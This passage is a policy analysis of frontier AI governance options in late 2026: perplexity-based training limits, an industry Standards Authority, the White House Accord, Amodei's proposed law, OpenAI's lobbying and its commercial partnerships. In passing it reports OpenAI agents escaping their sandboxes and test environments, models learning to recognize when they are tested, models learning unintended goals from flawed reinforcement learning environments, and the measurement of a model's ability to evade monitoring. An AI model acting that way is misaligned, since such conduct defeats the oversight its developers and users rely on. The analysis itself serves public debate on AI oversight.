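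| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small differences in score multiply over a long text. If a model's score falls from 0.76 to 0.70, it assigns a typical 100-token passage about 400 times as much probability as before. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would equal the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

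In the last row, Pachocki was extrapolating from recent progress, and he wrote of the new abilities, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". He added that labs may not be testing for them today, and that models will probably get better at recognizing when they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the whole paragraph, which presents the range as a forecast and does not propose 0.68 or 0.70 as the first limit.

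Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

If the curve is right, labs have little time to agree on a limit. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply during 2026. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI could therefore reach the 0.68–0.70 range before Altman's year ends.

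### Would a perplexity limit work?

A perplexity limit would apply early in a model's development. A lab can measure perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before it teaches the model to follow instructions or releases it. A lab could also often predict before a large run that the model would cross the limit. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

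The limit would also apply to unreleased models. Anthropic's loss data include three of these, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model is much more capable than anything Anthropic has released.

A limit on perplexity would also account for improvements in training methods better than a limit on training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released this year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet a compute limit could easily have missed them. Measuring perplexity would at least have shown the improvement.

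Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

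Kaplan also thinks labs could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A lab that could not improve its pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn to pursue goals people did not intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

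Comparing labs is harder still, because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose another lab's model gives the four-token passage the same overall probability of 0.04, but its software splits the passage into five tokens. Its log-perplexity is then 0.64 rather than 0.80, although it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit without an adjustment would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this is not hard. That is true if both labs test on the same text, because they can then compare the probability of the whole passage.

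But the labs use different text. OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and Anthropic uses its own code. Public text would be a poor replacement because a model may have seen it in training. The obvious solution is for an outside organization to run every lab's model on a secret set of texts, so a fair perplexity limit would need some kind of inspector.

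Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would fill the largest gap, though OpenAI could object to Anthropic's internal index just as Anthropic objects to OpenAI's code. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, raises the more basic objection that if labs limit only the models they train, they will keep discovering better methods, and progress could jump as soon as someone breaks the limit or steals the methods. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or make labs wait before using new models.

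### What is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI?

The industry itself could provide the inspector. In July 2026 Hassabis called for a US-led body to independently test the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026). In September OpenAI confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as AFP reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

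Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight of the body. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and they now intend to go ahead without federal oversight. They have not said what the body could do to a lab that ignored its standards.

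The founders also reportedly hadn't settled whether the body would test models itself, as Hassabis proposed, or leave testing to the auditors it certifies. If it did its own testing, every lab would face the same tests, and the body could keep them secret. But it would need expert staff, a lot of computing power and access to its members' most valuable files. Auditors could start sooner, because several organizations already evaluate models, but the labs would probably choose and pay them. Bond issuers paid the rating agencies in much the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that failed.

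The founders' attitude to outside evaluators is not very reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sought significant control over what evaluators publish because, they say, the findings could reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help attackers as well as competitors. But if a lab can stop an evaluator from reporting that a model failed, outsiders have no way of knowing about a breach.

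The comparison with FINRA also leaves out the legal backing that makes FINRA effective. US law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and an expelled broker loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. A lab, by contrast, could leave the Standards Authority and carry on as before.

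Without government oversight, the body might also break antitrust law by punishing a lab. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Dallas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate itself did not shield it from antitrust law, partly because no agency could review the order. If three leading labs punished a fourth for training too large a model, the fourth could bring a similar case.

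Some other labs may not want to join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

### What has the US government set up?

The Trump administration's main step so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed it in late September, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. Brockman attended the White House meeting for OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Zuckerberg also attended and spoke in favour of several layers of audits and controls.

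Under the Accord, each company mostly polices itself. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That fits what senior Republicans had been saying. Saunders (2026) writes in *AIPolitics 29* that House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that the companies were responsible for making AI safe, and that David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off approach, told the labs to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

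The White House was considering whether to strengthen the Accord by giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That could make external audits a legal duty for all six signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, which are not founding the Standards Authority. Altman has already tried to connect the Accord with OpenAI's proposal. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he noted that the labs had agreed under the Accord to establish safety standards, and argued that discussing perplexity could help.

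Some outside experts prefer standards that the government does not control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and audits rather than a regulator that answers to the White House. Such a regulator could favour companies that pleased the president. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the voluntary framework a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governance unanswered.

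Karpf (2026), by contrast, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a few companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that only regulation changes what the market rewards. He also notes that Amodei, who wants the industry to slow down, runs the company that is winning the race.

### What would Amodei's law add?

Amodei's essay of 30 November is the most developed proposal for a binding American law to come from a leading lab. Amodei calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" and organizes it around five elements:

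- labs would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the labs
- evaluators would work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a further set of rules would govern the pace of frontier AI generally.

Embedded evaluators might have noticed the escapes from OpenAI's internal sandboxes. The speed limit comes closest to the purpose of Altman's agency. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is a voluntary version of such a limit, and a law would require the same of OpenAI and Google. Each lab could then wait without falling behind the others, at least within the United States.

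Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and his earlier plan was to hold safety talks with China while continuing to limit chip exports. China may well see those two aims as incompatible.

Any such law needs a threshold, and McCandlish's disclosure shows how easily Congress could set it too high. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later stages such as reinforcement learning. If McCandlish's figures count those stages too, most of this year's Claude models fall below that threshold, and a federal law that used the same one could exempt much of the frontier. Congress could set a lower threshold, but that would bring in smaller developers. It could instead cover any company that spends above a certain amount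 on AI research, which would also address Stein-Perlman's objection because the law would regulate the lab rather than one model.

Congress is the bigger obstacle. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats will control both houses from January, and members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for strict regulation. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a bill would still have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so many Republicans would have to vote against their own president. Amodei's proposals have also been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. A narrower law on audits or incident reporting looks more achievable by October 2027 than a speed limit.

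### Steps towards an agency, or a way to avoid choosing?

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | The labs, jointly | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Standards Authority | A body founded by three labs | Certified auditors, and possibly the body itself | Not set out |
| White House Accord | Mainly each company | Internal and external auditors, and boards | No legal penalty while it is voluntary |
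| Amodei's proposed law | Congress, or a regulator it empowers | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Whatever penalties Congress chooses |

The best argument that these are steps towards an agency is that they follow the order OpenAI laid out in 2023, from voluntary rules to national laws and finally an international authority. An agency could do little without auditors and a measure they can apply across labs, and the current efforts might produce both. There is also some demand for an international authority. Stan reports that the EU and 21 countries jointly called in September for frontier AI to come under international supervision. Shared limits also meet Altman's October condition in principle, because OpenAI would stop at the same point as its rivals.

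These measures could be a way for OpenAI to avoid choosing. As the last column of the table shows, OpenAI can support the limits, the Standards Authority and the Accord all at once without giving anyone the power to stop its training. None of the three has a deadline for becoming something stronger. They could also make a law less likely, because politicians who believe that the companies should be responsible for safety can cite them as proof that the companies are taking that responsibility. And the labs could set the first perplexity limit so low that nobody would reach it for years.

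On present evidence the second argument is stronger, though OpenAI's motives may be good. Publishing the loss data was a real sacrifice, and OpenAI and its partners did first ask for federal oversight of the Standards Authority. But when the government declined, the labs kept the body without that oversight, which shows how the weaker arrangement can be adopted by default.

A law with a speed limit and real penalties, by contrast, could stop OpenAI against its will. It would not bind Chinese labs, so it could not fully replace an international agency, but it would make the agency's job much smaller. American and Chinese regulators would each inspect their own companies, and the agency would mainly need to check that both were doing so honestly. OpenAI would then have little reason to merge, since its American rivals would be under the same limits.

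## What would OpenAI have to lobby for under each choice?

If OpenAI chose the agency, it would have to ask Washington for an international agreement, a law letting foreign inspectors into American labs, and rules for tracking chips. A merger would need an antitrust exemption and the consent of several foreign governments. So far, OpenAI has mostly lobbied for light rules on today's models and one federal standard in place of many state laws. Those requests fit neither path and are roughly what a company would request if it just wanted to keep competing.

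### How much does OpenAI spend, and on what?

Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying, which subjects they raise and which parts of government they contact. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI first spent more than $1 million in a quarter in early 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts its spring spending at $1.2 million. The table also uses figures from Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, and the watchdog Revolving Door Project.

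| Quarter | OpenAI's federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $560,000 | Axios |
| April–June 2025 | about $620,000 | Calculated from OpenAI's totals |
| July–September 2025 | $920,000 | Legis1 |
| October–December 2025 | $890,000 | OpenAI |
| January–March 2026 | $1.02 million | Revolving Door Project |
| April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Issue One |

OpenAI spent about $2.2 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double the $1.18 million it spent a year earlier. That is still small compared with Meta, which spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

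POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter. That count isn't comparable with the table, because it implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the separate reports that outside lobbying firms file, which would count some money twice.

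OpenAI named specific bills in its early lobbying filings. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four, including one on managing AI risks in federal agencies and another on deceptive AI in elections. By the end of 2025 OpenAI was reporting only the topics of AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The law requires bill numbers where practicable. Topics this broad show almost nothing about what OpenAI lobbied for, though even a bill number wouldn't show whether it supported or opposed the bill.

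In the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists reported contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House, and the Commerce and Labor departments. They reported none with the State Department, which would negotiate an international agency, or with the Justice Department and the FTC, which review mergers. The quarter ended more than nine months before Altman's talk, so these contacts are a baseline and not evidence of what OpenAI wants now.

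### Where does OpenAI stand on existing laws?

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. It wrote to the Trump administration in support of this, according to the Revolving Door Project. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws. In its November 2025 recommendations, OpenAI wrote that almost all uses of today's technology should carry "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and not face "a 50-state patchwork". The advocacy group Tech Oversight accuses OpenAI and several larger companies of wanting blanket preemption, which would ban all state AI laws.

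Congress has been reluctant to block state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Lehane had a backup strategy, which he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI would persuade a "critical mass" of states to pass AI safety laws that the industry could accept, and together these would amount to a national policy.

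Judging by its positions on state bills, OpenAI seems comfortable with disclosure and much less so with outside control, although the only clear test of the latter is California's SB 1047. That bill, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, OpenAI did not endorse California's milder SB 53, which mainly requires labs to publish safety plans and report incidents, but a spokesperson said the company was "happy with the outcome". OpenAI then claimed credit for bringing New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements, close to SB 53, and publicly supported a similar bill in Illinois.

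OpenAI's position in Europe has changed in a similar way. In 2022 it told EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, as Time magazine later reported. In 2025 it signed the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and asked California to treat signatories as complying with state rules too. The Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model and order its withdrawal from the EU market. OpenAI has therefore already accepted, at least in practice, a foreign regulator with power over its products, though the Commission has no comparable power to stop a training run in the United States.

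OpenAI's position on the federal bills of autumn 2026 is less clear. It backed Trump's June executive order, which lets labs voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to check a model's cybersecurity risks before release. In September, Lehane asked for binding federal standards with independent assessment. Anthropic's draft bill would go further by letting the Commerce Department halt training or use in cases of extreme danger. 龙 writes that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, oppose regulation of that kind, but doesn't give OpenAI's position.

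### What do its executives fund?

OpenAI's executives also make political donations, which are separate from lobbying and much larger than the company's lobbying budget. Many go to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Election filings for 2025 show that Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC also funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That is more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year. The couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Tools for Humanity, a start-up he co-founded and chairs, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million, according to the Revolving Door Project.

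Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations to AI industry groups before the midterm elections. The total combines donations from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with those from individuals such as Altman, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent. Press descriptions also don't clearly separate company donations from individual ones. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs as "backed by OpenAI and a16z" and says they aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

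The clearest case is Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future campaigned against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary, while groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million on the other side (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). OpenAI was taking credit for the final form of the RAISE Act while its president, Brockman, was funding a group that attacked the act's sponsor. OpenAI and the group are legally separate, and Brockman is free to spend his own money. But a senator whom OpenAI asked to support an international agency might reasonably wonder whether the request or Brockman's spending reflected the company's position.

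### What would the agency path require?

OpenAI would first have to help persuade a president to negotiate an agreement, which the present administration has refused to consider. A treaty would then need approval from two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make some international agreements without a treaty vote, but giving inspectors legal powers over private companies would almost certainly require an act of Congress.

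The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the nearest American precedent, because it sends international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law governing inspections until October 1998. Under that law, inspectors need a warrant if a company refuses them entry, the government must protect trade secrets, and the president can deny an inspection that threatens national security. The main American chemical industry association lobbied for the treaty and had helped design the inspections. OpenAI would have to do the same for an AI treaty, and a law on this model would still let the president keep inspectors out of a lab on national security grounds.

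Export rules would also need to change. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it, so foreign inspectors might need licences or a special exemption before they could examine a lab's methods.

The agency would also need to know where the chips are, and two bills already in Congress could help. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sold abroad to have a way of verifying their location, and the Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. Supporting these bills would be a change for OpenAI, which did not list export controls among its lobbying topics at the end of 2025. Anthropic lobbied on export controls in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

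OpenAI has two reasons to be careful with chip bills. It is due to use the first gigawatt of a planned data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, so stricter tracking would apply to its own computers. The bills' sponsors also want to keep chips from China, but an international agency needs China to join, which would be harder if Beijing regarded the tracking system as part of a blockade.

### What would the merger path require?

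OpenAI would need Congress to exempt a full merger from the Clayton Act. The exemptions discussed so far, which the White House called "moat-digging", would let separate labs coordinate but not merge.

Congress has exempted a specific merger from antitrust law before. In June 1966 the two professional American football leagues agreed to merge, and by November they had a law protecting the deal, attached to an unrelated tax bill. Two powerful Louisiana legislators helped pass it, and New Orleans received a team a week before the president signed it. So an exemption can pass in five months if powerful legislators want it. But an exemption for AI labs would be harder to pass, because Meta, Nvidia and much of both parties would oppose the merger, while the football merger had little organized opposition.

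The exemption would also have to override state antitrust laws, or state attorneys general could sue under those instead. OpenAI would again be asking for preemption, which would be far harder to defend for a monopoly than for a single safety standard.

An American law wouldn't bind the European Commission, Britain's competition authority or China. OpenAI would have to persuade each separately, probably by promising their countries access to the merged lab's models. If the labs chose a joint institution, governments would also expect a say in running it, and Congress would have to approve any American public money.

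### What would backing neither require?

This choice would require the fewest new requests. OpenAI would keep asking for one federal standard, voluntary testing before release, and light rules for models below the frontier. But a bill to preempt state laws usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which is why OpenAI turned to the states.

If OpenAI tried to win outright, it would lobby more on chips, electricity and building permits than on safety law. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google as fights over data centres and energy grew. Altman has also urged the administration to take a 1–5% stake in OpenAI, according to the Revolving Door Project. That would give the government a financial interest in a company it is supposed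 to regulate.

| Choice | Main requests | OpenAI's present position | How large a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | A treaty or agreement, access for inspectors, chip tracking | Favours an international organization; no request for binding powers over training | Large |
| Merger | An antitrust exemption for a merger, approval abroad | Has sought legal cover for a slowdown, not for a merger | Very large |
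| Neither | Preemption, light rules, voluntary or advisory testing | Already asks for most of this | Small |

A lab that sincerely wanted an international agency could also ask for a federal standard first, because the agency would find it easier to work with one American regulator than with 50 states. The last row therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI has quietly chosen neither option. Whether the standard included a power to stop would distinguish a lab that wanted an agency from one that had chosen neither.

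### Can OpenAI ask for an agency and oppose binding rules at home?

In a letter opposing California's SB 1047, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set safety rules for frontier models because the models affect national security. But OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law would not let even the national evaluator block a deployment. Altman's international agency would need more power than that, and it could not operate in the United States without a kind of domestic law that OpenAI has not requested.

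OpenAI's answer is that the two demands concern different technologies. In November 2025 it described two schools of thought about AI. In the first, AI is "normal technology" that society can handle with conventional policy, and OpenAI put today's models roughly in that group. In the second, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. OpenAI argued that typical regulation couldn't do much in that case, so it proposed working with the executive branches of several countries instead. "The high-order bit should be accountability to public institutions," it wrote, meaning that accountability matters more than the form it takes.

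This position is coherent and consistent with OpenAI's 2023 plan to exempt models well below a threshold. A company can oppose licences for chatbots and still want inspectors for superintelligence. But the position depends on being able to tell which of the two worlds we are in, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI's own agents had escaped their test environments and the company was calling for limits on superintelligence. The distinction also doesn't explain the weak evaluator in the June blueprint, which was about frontier models.

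The preference for executive branches is also a problem. Agreements between executives are faster than treaties, but a later president can usually abandon them. They also give legislatures less say, although Altman wrote in April that key decisions about AI should be "made via democratic processes" and "not just made by AI labs".

### Would strict rules protect the leading labs?

龙 reports that Zuckerberg and Huang argue rules like those in Anthropic's draft would burden new developers too heavily and lead to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Some members of Congress make a similar charge against Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

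If two audits a year and the staff to support them cost $20 million, a lab that earns $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one that earns $100 million would spend 20%. Investors may decide the smaller lab is not worth funding. The larger labs also know more about the tests because they helped design them.

A threshold can remove much of this problem. California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small start-ups don't have to meet them. The burden then falls on companies growing towards the threshold and on rich latecomers. Meta is a rich latecomer, which gives Zuckerberg a commercial reason to object. Huang has one too, because his company sells the chips whose use an agency might restrict. According to Issue One, both men also sit on a White House advisory council on AI, so they have some access to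 the rule-making they criticize.

The charge is stronger against some rules than others. Licences and expensive audits favour companies with money and lawyers. A cap on capability mostly restrains the leader, because followers can keep improving until they reach the same cap. OpenAI would therefore give up more under an agency that could stop training than under one that only certified labs. Chip tracking falls in between, since the leading labs own the most chips but can also best afford the monitoring.

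A merger with an antitrust exemption would prove the critics right almost by definition, because it would openly protect the incumbents from competition. Preemption can also serve incumbents by replacing strict state laws with a weak federal one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", since Anthropic has donated $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. Anthropic's donations may still be self-interested, and OpenAI would face the same suspicion if it funded candidates who wanted an agency.

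### Which filings and testimony would reveal a change?

OpenAI's lobbying report for October to December 2026, the quarter of Altman's talk, is due on 20 January 2027. Further reports are due in April, July and October. The October report should arrive about a week after the one-year deadline, so only three reports will be available before the deadline.

The strongest sign of the agency path in OpenAI's lobbying reports would be a first contact with the State Department, especially one listed under foreign relations. Lobbying on chip-tracking bills would be weaker evidence, since OpenAI has commercial reasons to do that anyway. Signs of the merger path would be contacts with the Justice Department or the FTC and lobbying on an antitrust bill that covers mergers. If the labs set up a joint research venture and notified the government to limit their liability, a notice would appear in the Federal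 Register, the US government's official journal.

These reports can leave out a lot. They don't cover meetings with foreign governments, although the EU keeps its own register of lobbyists. OpenAI also belongs to TechNet, a trade association that lobbies against state AI rules and spent $440,000 in Washington in the second quarter of 2026. If OpenAI endorsed binding inspections while TechNet fought them, the endorsement would be worth much less. Election filings list donations by Brockman and Altman, and might show a change in whom Leading the Future supports before OpenAI changed its own lobbying.

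Testimony could settle more than any of these forms, because senators can ask direct questions and demand written answers afterwards. They could ask whether OpenAI would support a law letting a regulator stop a training run that the company considered safe, and whether it would let foreign inspectors see an unreleased model. Altman said in September that the industry and "ideally" foreign governments should come together on pauses, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Answering yes to both questions, with bill text attached, would commit OpenAI much more firmly than that statement does.

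## What would each choice do to OpenAI's partnerships?

An international agency would need access to data centres that belong to OpenAI's suppliers, and OpenAI might have to keep paying for the data centres while its training was stopped. A merger would raise hard questions about OpenAI's contracts, especially Microsoft's licence to its models. Backing neither would leave the contracts as they are, but OpenAI can probably meet them only if it keeps growing quickly. Most of the contracts are secret, though company announcements and Microsoft's filings give the main terms.

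### What are the terms with Microsoft?

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI. New investment has probably reduced that percentage. Microsoft has committed $13 billion in funding and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's filings.

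OpenAI's current terms with Microsoft come from an amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, though its products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The Decoder reports that the two companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break the earlier contract.

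The amendment also removed a clause tied to AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, some of Microsoft's rights ended once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technological progress. The share is 20%, according to heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. The cap is less certain because the only figure, $38 billion, comes from a news aggregator (Particle News' *OpenAIMicrosoft Deal Caps Revenue Share at $38 Billion, Shifts to Non-Exclusive Licensing*). Without the clause, OpenAI can no longer end these payments by reaching AGI, so it has one less commercial reason to get there quickly.

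OpenAI has also agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that the purchases were still planned in late October.

Microsoft now depends heavily on money from OpenAI. It received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that June (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next quarter it received $10 billion, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). The $10 billion is two-thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, relays an estimate that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's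 AI revenue.

### Who else funds and supplies OpenAI?

In February 2026 OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon paid $15 billion at first, and the rest depended on conditions that reportedly included OpenAI listing on the stock market or achieving AGI. SoftBank expected its total holding to reach about $65 billion by October, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

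Some of these investors also sell computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to spend about $138 billion on Amazon's cloud over roughly eight years. Its largest reported contract is with Oracle, for about $300 billion of capacity over about five years from 2027. These terms may have changed since.

| Partner | What it provides | What OpenAI has agreed to | Does it also back a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
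| Microsoft | Funding, computing power | $250 billion of purchases, a share of revenue, a licence through 2032 | Anthropic, and it builds its own models |
| Amazon | Funding, computing power | About $138 billion of purchases | Anthropic |
| Nvidia | Funding, chips | Large chip purchases, many of them through cloud companies | Anthropic |
| SoftBank | Funding | No comparable purchases known | No other frontier lab, as far as is known |
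| Oracle | Computing power | Reportedly about $300 billion of purchases | No comparable investment known |

The last column matters for a merger, but also for how much support OpenAI can expect in a crisis. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain in one quarter on its Anthropic investment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Nvidia as a close partner of Anthropic even after the two had argued publicly over chip exports to China. If OpenAI fell behind, these companies could recover some of their losses by selling more to Anthropic.

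### What power does the US government have over OpenAI?

The US government is a fairly small customer by comparison. OpenAI's first contract with the Pentagon, in June 2025, was worth up to $200 million. But the government has shown that it can and will restrict who uses OpenAI's models.

In February 2026 the Pentagon insisted that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). Officials threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to take the software anyway (Bloomberg, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). One official said the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three labs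 (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026).

At the end of that month, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said its contract kept similar limits. Several defence contractors had begun to leave Anthropic for other providers, according to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations. But the analysis also concluded that the law did not support the Pentagon's broad demand that companies stop doing business with Anthropic.

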